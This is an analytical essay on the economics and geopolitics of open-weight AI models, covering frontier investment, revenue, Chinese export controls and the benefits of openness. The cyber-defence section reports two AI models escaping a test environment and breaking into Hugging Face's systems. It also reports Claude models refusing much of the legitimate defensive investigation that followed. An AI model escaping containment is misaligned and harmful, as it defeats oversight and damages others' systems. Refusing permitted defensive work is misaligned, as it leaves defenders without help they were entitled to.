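Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes companies invest less. In a 1962 essay, Kenneth Arrow compared a monopolist with a firm in a competitive industry, when each could invent a cheaper way of making the same product. He concluded that the competitive firm has more reason to invest. It earns almost nothing beforehand, so nearly all the profit from the invention is a gain, whereas the monopolist's new profit would partly replace the good profit it already earns. Arrow assumed, however, that the inventor keeps exclusive rights to the invention, and an AI developer whose lead lasts a few months has much weaker exclusivity.

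In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors used data on British listed companies from 1973 to 1994 to show that innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. They argue that closely matched companies innovate to get ahead of each other, while a company that has fallen behind has little reason to catch up if competition will take away the profit.

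The lead-time model gives the same pattern if the developer can also keep selling its old model. Suppose, again for illustration, that the old model earns $0.8 billion a month and a successor would earn $1 billion. With no open rivals, the successor adds only $2.4 billion over a year, less than the $5 billion it costs, and the developer has no reason to build it.

Now suppose an open model has matched the old one and cut its margin by 90 percent. The old model will earn only about $1 billion in the coming year. A successor with a six-month lead would earn $6.6 billion, about $5.6 billion more, so it is worth building. With a three-month lead it would earn $3.9 billion, about $2.9 billion more, which again isn't enough to justify the investment. In this example, the developer needs a lead of about 5.3 months. Competition from open models can thus lead a developer to make investments that a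 monopolist would skip, but it can also prevent them if the open models catch up too quickly.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete with one another, however, so they would have a strong reason to improve their models even if no open ones existed. Open models therefore probably add less incentive to improve than Arrow's comparison of monopoly with competition suggests, but they reduce margins just as much.

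Nathan Lambert thinks the fall in margin matters less than it seems, because the customers who pay most will always want the best model. In an Interconnects essay of June 2026, he argued that open and closed models are "on different exponentials". People who rely on coding agents, which write and run software for them, get noticeably more done with a better model. Lambert would pay $2,000 a month for the tools available then. He also expects closed developers to keep their advantage by designing the model, the software around it and the hardware together, whereas an open model has to work on many companies' systems.

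Lambert expects open models to supply a different and eventually larger market. A business finds one that is good enough for a particular task, sets it up and keeps it for years. Several companies compete to host such models, so prices fall close to cost. He expects closed developers to lose much of their API business as a result, and to offer their newest models through APIs later than in their own products, partly to avoid distillation. That delay would lengthen L. He also thinks makers of open models may lack the revenue to keep up with rising development costs, which would lengthen L further.

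### After DeepSeek R1

The release of DeepSeek's R1 was the first large test of these arguments. A week later, on 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors doubted whether AI would need so many chips.

Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $250 billion on buildings and equipment in all of 2024, and about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. InterCapital put Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue extended over twelve months) at $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion a year later. It reached $47 billion in late May 2026.

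Prices did fall. OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80 percent in June 2025. According to Vontobel, developers paid $30 in 2023 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and well under a dollar in 2026 for an open model of similar ability. R1 doesn't account for the whole decline, because better chips and more efficient software also cut costs, and prices were already falling before it appeared.

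Customers responded by using much more. Card payments handled by the American company Ramp, which Vontobel cites, show that business use of tokens rose about tenfold in a year and a half while total spending more than quadrupled, so the average price per token fell by somewhat less than 60 percent. Ramp's customers are largely mid-sized American companies, and a small number of heavy users account for much of the growth, so the figures may not hold for the whole market. Still, they are some evidence against the fear that cheap open models would leave closed developers without income.

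### After Kimi K3

Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July 2026, when frontier companies were spending far more than in early 2025. On 8 July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) had put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion. By the end of September, OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. These last two figures are measured slightly differently, but together the companies were clearly earning more than before K3.

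Anthropic's revenue also shows signs of pressure. Between the second and third quarters, the company lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts on new model versions and to contractual discounts. Nolan suggested that competitors' lower prices may have been a reason. The loss was about 3.4 percent of what revenue would otherwise have been, much smaller than the 70 or 90 percent fall in margin in the worked example. However, K3's weights were available for only the last nine weeks of the quarter, and large customers often sign longer contracts.

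Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz thought this was mainly because its models had been weaker than those of OpenAI and others for a while. He noted that users disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50 percent in the same quarter, which is consistent with his explanation, because K3 should have hurt OpenAI too if it were the main cause.

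Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft barely changed their combined spending plans for 2026, from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Demand for computing remained strong. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses, and Anthropic's rush to buy expensive short-term capacity suggests that it had more customers than it could serve.

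By mid-2026, open models handled most of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, but accounted for only a small share of the spending. Lambert's account predicts both this and the growth in the number of Anthropic's large customers. About 950 businesses each brought Anthropic more than $100,000 a year in September 2025, and more than 11,900 did a year later, although they could have chosen much cheaper open models.

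OpenAI's revenue figures became much worse in the autumn. Forlini, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, wrote in December that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged for two months and about 20 percent below the company's target. OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to Huxiu. Open models may have had some effect, since K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, but the reporting points mainly to other causes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, disappointed several early testers and took 5.9 percent of API spending, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage. Google's new Neon model was also gaining users, and Anthropic was ahead among business customers. Amazon's open model Ergo came out in the first days of December, too late to explain the two months without growth.

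Both companies faced the same open rivals that autumn, yet investors bought more of Anthropic's shares than it had first planned to offer, at a higher price, while OpenAI struggled to fill a smaller round. Open models alone can't explain the difference. They could still have hurt OpenAI more, because about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while OpenAI depends more on consumers. OpenAI had passed 100 million paying ChatGPT users by early December, so its weak revenue growth did not mean customers were leaving in large numbers.

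The figures are uncertain. Forlini noted that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates annualised revenue, and companies can extrapolate a year's revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single good day. Anthropic's third-quarter results are more reliable because they come from a regulatory filing, but the company has not yet published results for October and November.

Open models have not stopped frontier investment from growing, as it has risen after every major open release so far. Investment might have grown even faster without them, but this is unknown because chips were scarce, businesses were adopting AI quickly and closed companies were competing hard after both R1 and K3. Much of the current spending also follows contracts signed years ahead, so a loss of confidence caused by K3 might not affect data-centre budgets until 2027 or later. A surplus of chips would be a better test,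 because scarcity would no longer limit how far open models could push prices down.

### Weak points of private funding

Private investors can lose confidence faster than developers can cut their costs. On 4 December, when the report of OpenAI's flat revenue appeared, shares in Nvidia fell 8 percent and those in CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, fell 12 percent. The report was not the only cause, since Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Anthropic's shares barely moved and were still 45 percent above the offering price. A long slump would be more serious, because Anthropic would still owe money under contracts it can't cancel, and OpenAI would still need about $40 billion a year. The essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for public ownership if that happens.

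Investors' money also creates pressure to release models early. If an open rival will arrive on a fixed date, each month a developer spends on further safety testing shortens its lead by a month. In the worked example, that month costs $0.7 billion when d is 0.7 and $0.9 billion when it is 0.9. Developers sometimes accept the cost, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. He also found that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. A company that believes this has a commercial reason to hurry the research that most worries safety advocates.

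Frontier developers have few funders, and several of these are also suppliers or competitors. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells a rival to Claude. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, rents it computing capacity and now publishes an open model. If demand fell, these companies would lose revenue as suppliers and value as shareholders at the same time, leaving them less cash for the next funding round when developers needed it most. They have limited say over what Anthropic does with the money, because its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares and a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters.

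Rounds of this size also attract money from abroad. SoftBank of Japan led a $40 billion round for OpenAI in 2025, and state-owned funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. Such investors may want only a return, or they may also hope for data centres at home or early access to new models. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars every year is in a weak position to refuse. Listing on a stock exchange widens the choice of investors but also lets foreign funds buy shares without negotiating with the company.

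## Why companies give model weights away

An open-weight model costs as much to train as a closed one of the same quality. Once the weights are public, other companies can usually sell access to the model and keep the money. Developers publish weights anyway because they expect to earn from something else, such as chips, hosting or later models. Those expectations can change, and the supply of the strongest open models also depends on the Chinese government.

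### Selling what goes with the model

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, as they do printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. In a made-up example, a business spends $100 to use a closed model, with $60 going to the model's developer and $40 to the company that supplies the computing. If the business switches to a free model and still spends $100, sellers of computing receive $100 instead of $40. A company that sells computing can therefore gain by giving models away.

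Nvidia has the clearest reason to give model weights away. Its chips run most AI models, so it gains from heavier use of its Nemotron models, whoever hosts them. It has less reason to publish a model as good as the best closed ones, because closed developers are among the heaviest users of its chips and it has invested in one of them, Anthropic.

Cloud companies have the same motive, but it is weaker because competitors can host the same open model. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) summarises a theoretical model by the economist Leisten, in which opening an AI model pays if services such as hosting are profitable enough and outside developers' applications increase demand for them. A cloud company can also host models that others paid to train. Amazon still built Ergo, probably because it wants something to offer customers who refuse to use Chinese models, or whom Washington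 may forbid to use them. Amazon also designs its own AI chips, and a model that runs well on them helps to sell them.

An essay in Lawfare applies this logic to countries, comparing China's open models with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold abroad twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on that equipment and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a downloaded model, unlike a telephone exchange, can be copied, and it can run on hardware from several countries.

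### Lowering rivals' prices

Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue the way it would for a closed developer. He also complained that Apple's rules had restricted what Meta could build on phones, and he didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. Each Llama release limited what OpenAI and Google could charge for models of similar quality, at little cost to Meta.

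Jamison and Yu cite Zuckerberg's explanation from 2023, which stressed a larger market share and a community of developers around Meta's models rather than lower prices for rivals. But the licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which kept its largest rivals from using the model freely.

A company loses this motive once it has a model worth selling. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta then spent heavily on a new research group. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new line of flagship models, without the weights. Meta still publishes smaller models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to one of them, Muse Glimmer, as an example of an open model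 that runs on a personal device. Meta was still keeping its best models closed when Zuckerberg defended broad access in July 2026.

Chinese developers may also have given Meta less reason to publish its weights. If Moonshot and DeepSeek already push prices down, Meta benefits without paying to train another free model.

### Attracting developers and building trust

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022: the United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. A company with fewer chips and an unfamiliar name can use a free model to advertise itself to customers.

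Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, who runs product strategy there, explained that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn from its API. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said a company had to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". He also thought a Chinese company had no other way into the American market, where "people just don't accept your API". An American business that won't send its data to Beijing may still run a Chinese model on its own machines.

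The publicity can attract many customers and large investments. Kimi K3 brought Moonshot more subscribers than it could serve. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

Once a company is well known, however, another free release adds less to its reputation and may cost it more in lost sales. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only through an API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release all the weights and managers who prioritized API revenue. Even in China, some large companies have rejected open release. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed.

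### Customers who want their own copy

Some customers will pay for a model only if they can hold the weights. A bank may not be allowed to send records to an outside service, and a defence ministry may need a model that works without the internet. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the open letter of July 2026, argued that businesses also worry about becoming locked into one provider and losing the knowledge they have built up with its model. The developer gives the weights away and charges for installing, adapting and maintaining the model.

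Reflection AI, an American startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025, with Nvidia among its investors. It planned to publish weights, keep its training data and methods private, and earn money from large companies and governments. The French company Mistral made its name with an open model in September 2023, sold Mistral Large as a closed model from February 2024, and published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

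If a bank wants its own copy of a model, Mistral or Reflection could supply the weights under a private contract without publishing them, and the bank would be just as well served. Publishing mainly helps the developer find such customers. But it also lets those customers hire someone else to install the model, so a developer with enough contracts may prefer to stop publishing.

### Side releases by closed developers

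OpenAI had a different aim when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. A closed developer can publish a model that is clearly weaker than its best product but good enough to compete with other companies' open models. Users who want a free model then learn to work with the developer's software and may later pay for a better model. Even the larger gpt-oss model competed only with OpenAI's smaller paid models, so the release took few sales from OpenAI's top models. Google can gain from its Gemma models in the same way.

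A developer with this motive has no reason to make the open model nearly as capable as its flagship, or to release models on a schedule. Nearly six years passed between the full release of GPT-2 and gpt-oss, and during most of that time OpenAI saw no advantage in publishing a language model's weights. A business that plans around such releases has to guess when the next one will suit the developer.

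### Openness as an investment

Much of the return on an open release comes later, if it comes at all. Jamison and Yu, economists at the University of Florida, estimated how much that later return has to be worth. They used data from Hugging Face and each model's documentation to measure how open the model was, how good it was, and how many outside developers built on it.

Their account of the market has two stages. The owner of a model chooses how open to make it, on a scale that runs up to 1 for fully open. Outside developers then decide which model to build on, if any. Each model's appeal to them is an index

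D = Aq + βO + γqO + αp + other features

in which q is the model's quality, O its openness and p the cost of each use. For a closed model, p is the API price; for an open one, it is the cost of computing. The effect of openness, β, could be positive or negative, because an open model is easier to adapt but leaves its users to do the maintenance. The term γqO allows openness to be worth more, or less, in a better model.

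A model's share of developers is exp(D) / (1 + the sum of exp(D) for all models), where the 1 represents developers who use none of them. If there are only two models and each has D = 0, each gets a third of the developers and the last third uses neither. If greater openness raises one model's D to 1, its share rises to 58 percent.

Openness also helps the owner improve its next model, because the owner learns from outside developers' adapted versions, applications and evidence of what users need. A better model then attracts more developers, who produce more to learn from. A profit-maximising owner makes its model more open until the cost of a little more openness equals its immediate benefit plus its discounted future benefit.

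Jamison and Yu set the cost of openness so that their model reproduced the level of openness that companies had actually chosen. They then calculated how much of that cost each benefit covered. By their preliminary estimate, short-term benefits covered less than half. If so, for every $100 that openness costs a company today, the company must expect to gain more than $50 from later generations of its models.

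The economists inferred the future benefit from the companies' choices rather than observing it in their accounts. If a company publishes weights to please a government or hurt a competitor, the method would probably count that as expected future profit. The economists also assume that companies settle how open a model will be well before release, because training and safety work take months. That is doubtful for the weights, which a company can decide to withhold on the last day. Open developers may also learn less than the theory requires, since, as Nathan Lambert has pointed out, they see little of what happens on other people's machines.

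If the estimate is roughly right, companies will keep publishing weights only while they are willing to wait for the revenue. Suppose publishing a model's weights costs a company $100, brings in $45 now and adds future revenue worth $60 today. The company gains $5. If investors become less patient and value that future revenue at only $50, publishing loses $5 and the company should keep its next model closed. DeepSeek may come under this pressure as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

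Success can have the same effect, because a better model earns more through an API, so giving it away forfeits more revenue. Jamison and Yu cite a 2025 study by Habibi, who found that the incentive to publish may decline as models approach the frontier. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who argue that rivals learn from open models too, which can reduce investment. Meta and Alibaba fit Habibi's pattern, but Moonshot so far does not, since it published K3.1 Pro when the model was only about two months behind the frontier.

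### Why Beijing supports open weights

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so their developers can act on their own motives only within limits that Beijing sets. Beijing censors the internet, yet it lets companies publish models that it can never recall. Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, explain this policy mainly as a response to a shortage of computing power. Open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models on their own hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5 percent of America's computing capacity and was two years behind as a result. On benchmarks, the gap between models is a matter of months, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 14 percent for capacity added since 2022, but by either estimate of capacity China is far behind in chips.

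Publishing weights also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can then tune their products to the model. The United States has no established legal means of stopping the spread of published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

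The Chinese government offers open models to other countries as a form of aid. In July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 member countries and promised to help poorer countries catch up. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also accept the technical standards that come with them.

Security is another reason for openness. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces need a model's weights to run it offline on secret data. But they and Chinese chipmakers could get the weights privately, so neither of these reasons requires Beijing to let foreigners download them. Beijing does have to allow foreign downloads if it wants influence abroad and free improvements from foreign developers.

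A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights did little harm because few people had enough computing power to use the largest models dangerously, and because the United States already had better ones. Both reasons weaken as Chinese models improve and become cheaper to run.

Chinese scholars have proposed "tiered governance" to deal with the risk. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested in May 2026, at a discussion convened by a court of the Supreme People's Court, that developers of basic open models should only have to file paperwork. Under his proposal, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not publish technology vital to national security. In July, China's commerce ministry discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options went as far as barring public release, according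 to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Nine days after news of the talks broke, Xi Jinping gave a public speech encouraging open source and calling for laws and early-warning systems to keep AI secure.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reported 14 bans and 26 restrictions and quoted analysts who called the revision routine. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

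The draft restricts a large model if it meets any one of three criteria. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the Chinese text, lists them as at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. How the draft treats such a model depends on how it leaves China.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
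|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access to a restricted model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs a restricted model on other machines abroad | Needs a licence |
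| Exports a model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |

If Kimi K2.5 is typical, few current models would exceed the limit on computing power, since Epoch AI estimates that its training used about one-seventeenth of that limit. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the limit on size. The top-ten test could affect the lag most, because a smaller model that needs a licence when it is finished may not need one months later, once ten better models exist. If automatic licences became hard to get, developers could wait until then, and foreign users would receive weaker models. The draft also gives companies a reason to sell access instead of publishing weights, because the controls do not cover API sales.

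The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have published a final list by early December. Companies have already had to register since 16 October before exporting any technology on the draft list, though registration is not a licence. Stan reported that within a week, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and could publish models and license them abroad. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft appeared.

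Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, in the center's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, treats the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. Catherine Thorbecke, in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), takes it as a signal that Beijing could stop the releases but has not chosen to. Her reading fits the registrations and the K3.1 Pro release better. Predictions of a Chinese shutdown also have a poor record. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have made them since R1 appeared, and the releases have continued.

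### Whether a country can count on the supply

Many companies have reasons to publish weights, so open models are very unlikely to disappear as long as those companies decide independently. If five developers each had an independent 20 percent chance of stopping in a given year, the chance that all five would stop would be about 0.03 percent. But Chinese developers don't decide independently if one ministry can refuse them all a licence. A 10 percent chance of such a refusal would make it at least 10 percent likely that they would all stop, however many there were. The US government could cause a similar loss for American users by banning Chinese models. In either case, American users would have to wait for a replacement from Amazon or another company, which would publish for its own reasons and on no fixed timetable.

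A country can therefore expect to have some open models, but it can't count on a strong new one by a particular date. That may be enough for a business that can keep running last year's model. A hospital system or defence agency that needs regular replacements would need someone to take on a duty to supply them. Someone could accept that duty in return for public money, which the ATOM Project asks for to support American open models, or a law or agreement could require closed developers to release older models.

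## What wide use of open models brings

Supporters of open models expect them to lower prices, give users more control, help researchers and cyber defenders, and extend a country's influence abroad. The evidence is stronger for some of these benefits than for others. Most of them would come as readily from a Chinese open model as from an American one, which matters for a government deciding whether to pay for its own.

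### The July 2026 letter

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter hosted by Microsoft, is the best-known statement of the case for open models. Its signatories compare AI with software in the 1980s, when programmers began sharing code that now supports most of the internet. They argue that American leadership depends less on any single frontier model than on how widely AI spreads through factories, hospitals and small businesses. An organisation could run cheap specialised models for routine work and pay frontier prices only for the hardest problems. The signatories ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, give startups and researchers more computing capacity, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also want the law to leave ordinary distillation alone and deal separately with unlawful copying.

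Twenty-five organisations signed the first version. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories that day, by which time OpenAI had joined. The total had passed 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

Most of these organisations stand to gain from wide use of open models. They include chipmakers such as Nvidia, cloud companies such as Amazon, open developers such as Mistral, and Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten, which host open models for a fee. Uber, Spotify and DoorDash are potential customers, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that would otherwise pay closed developers. The claims may still be true, but the signatories give no figures, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

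### Lower prices

Competition between the companies that host open models keeps them cheap. In 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek V3 and competed on price and speed, while customers could get GPT-5 only from OpenAI or Microsoft. Extra sellers don't help much if the developer sets the price. For example, five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, and all charged the same.

These examples come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), the most detailed attempt to put a value on the competition. The two economists studied OpenRouter, the marketplace for many companies' models, from May to September 2025. They recorded each model's daily token use and the lowest price any host charged for it. They also matched the models to their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and to other measures of ability. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation,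 which signed the July letter.

Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, about 87 percent less than the $1.86 for closed models, and scored about 90 percent as high on GPQA. Yet closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens and took about 96 percent of the revenue. Some customers appeared to be paying more for weaker models. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

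To estimate the forgone savings, Nagle and Yue went through the summer of 2025 week by week. Whenever an open model was both cheaper than a closed one and better on a test, they moved all of the closed model's usage to the open one. Total spending on OpenRouter fell by 57 to 80 percent, depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement, with a median of 70.6 percent. OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market, so they applied the median to an estimate of all such spending in 2025:

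$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion

The market estimate is the less certain of the two numbers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated spending in the first half of the year at $8.6 billion, and Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth after that. If spending in the second half had only matched the first, the forgone saving would have been about $12 billion. Their two other methods of sizing the market gave higher results, up to $48.3 billion.

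Open models saved their actual users much less. Nagle and Yue calculated that if those users had switched to the cheapest closed model of equal or better quality, they would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more in total in 2025. The figure is so low partly because closed developers also sell cheap small models. Nagle and Yue also assumed that closed prices would have been the same without open rivals, so their estimate leaves out any price cuts those rivals forced.

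The $24.8 billion gain would have had a downside for a country that wants both tiers. If customers had switched, closed developers would have lost at least that much revenue, which helps pay for the next frontier models.

Customers may not have been wasting so much money. One reason for doubt is that OpenRouter's customers are unusual. They chose a service designed for switching between models, so Nagle and Yue think they are more willing than most to try open ones, and that customers elsewhere miss out on even larger savings. But OpenRouter's data leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines and large customers that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the data is more reliable on prices than on usage shares.

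Switching also costs money, because a company that has built its software and instructions around one model has to adapt and retest them for another. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, that an open model may be cheaper in the long run but costly at first. This expense has not been subtracted from the $24.8 billion.

The most serious doubt is whether test scores reflect quality. Epoch AI found that open models do relatively well on public tests compared with private ones, and a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in usefulness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of multi-step computer work, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent and the best open model 67.9 percent, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*. The open model's score was 81 percent of the closed model's, but it failed almost twice as often. A company that has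 to find and repair each failure may sensibly pay more for the closed model.

Nagle and Yue accept that reliability, safety and legal accountability may explain some of the preference for closed models, along with habit and ignorance of the alternatives. They could not separate these causes. The $24.8 billion is best understood as what customers paid for everything that token prices and test scores leave out, and some of that spending was probably worthwhile.

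Open models' share of usage on OpenRouter rose quickly after the study. In December the investor Tunguz (2025) still put it at 22 to 25 percent of tokens. By April 2026 Chinese open-weight developers alone had more than half of the volume tracked by Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), and in June Tunguz put all open models at 69.1 percent of the volume he could classify.

Their share of spending in 2026 is less certain. Mozilla put it at 4 percent in July, but that figure may not be new, since Nagle and Yue had found the same share for 2025. Codesota notes that premium vendors charge 10 to 30 times as much per token. At those ratios, 69 percent of tokens would account for 7 to 18 percent of spending.

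OpenRouter's revenue per token dropped by about 60 percent between March and the summer of 2026 as Chinese open models spread, Asplund reported in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. OpenRouter charges a percentage of what customers spend, so the average price they paid per token must have fallen by about as much, unless the percentage changed. Part of OpenRouter's growth was probably work that nobody would have paid a closed developer to do, which benefits users but doesn't save them money on an existing bill. The low prices also have a drawback, because the makers of popular open models may lack the money to maintain them, as the Open Source Initiative warns in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

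### Control over data and continuity

An organisation with its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house and use the same version for as long as it likes, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. Brookings adds that a vehicle or a search-and-rescue drone may be unable to wait for an answer from a distant data centre, or may lose its connection.

This control is easiest to get with small models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. Many of those will run on a single good computer. Few organisations own enough chips to run a model the size of Kimi K3, so most would rent it from a host and have to trust the host with their data. They could still change hosts without changing models, which customers of closed developers usually can't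 do.

Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared a Chinese model would send their queries to China even if it ran on local machines. They call this a misconception, because it confuses where a model was made with where it runs. A Chinese company does receive the data if the customer uses its API. But a model can have other problems wherever it runs. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) cites a US government finding that DeepSeek's models were more susceptible to cyber risks than comparable American ones, and warns that Chinese models may censor political topics.

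### Research that needs the weights

Open models allow some research that is impossible through an API. Scientists who want to know how a model reaches an answer have to record the numbers inside it as it works, change some of them and see what happens. An API normally returns only the finished text. Downloading a model also makes experiments repeatable, because the copy stays the same, while a hosted model may change between tests.

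Researchers can also build on an open model without paying to train one from scratch. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, adapted a small Qwen model to control robots. Staff at closed companies can do all of this with their own models, so the benefit goes mainly to universities and independent testers. Some studies need the training data as well as the weights. Tracing a model's false belief to the training documents it came from, for example, requires a fully open model such as Olmo.

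The value of this research is hard to measure. Luong cites early evidence from Georgetown University that academics use open models more because they can adapt them, but this evidence doesn't measure discoveries.

### Defence against cyberattack

The best example of open models helping defenders comes from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings reports that Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Claude Fable to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safety rules did not distinguish between analyzing an attack and launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which helped it work out how the intrusion had happened.

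Closed developers could avoid some of these refusals by giving verified defenders wider access, much as Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. But defenders would need to be approved before an emergency, while an open model already on their own machines is ready to use. Attackers can download the same model, so the incident doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

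The signatories of the July letter also argue that many people can examine an open model and find its faults, as they do with open-source software. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code to find a faulty line, correct it and send everyone the correction. Developers usually fix a model by training it further and releasing a new version, which people may or may not download.

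### Influence abroad

A country may gain influence when developers elsewhere build on its models, because their tools and working habits come to fit those models. Nagle expects poorer countries to rely on open models. He told Eastwood that if those models all come from China, American influence may shrink, as it has in parts of Africa and Asia where China invested in infrastructure.

To measure how far Chinese models have spread, Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and sorted them by where their developers are headquartered.

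| Measure of adoption | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2025 | 97 million | 177 million | 65 million |
| Total downloads by March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | 163 million |

Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. They had taken the lead in quality about seven months earlier, when DeepSeek V3 became the top open model in Arena's user votes. China's share of newly published modified versions rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. On OpenRouter, Chinese developers had 72.7 percent of open-model tokens in January 2026, though that figure covers only the ten most-used open models that month.

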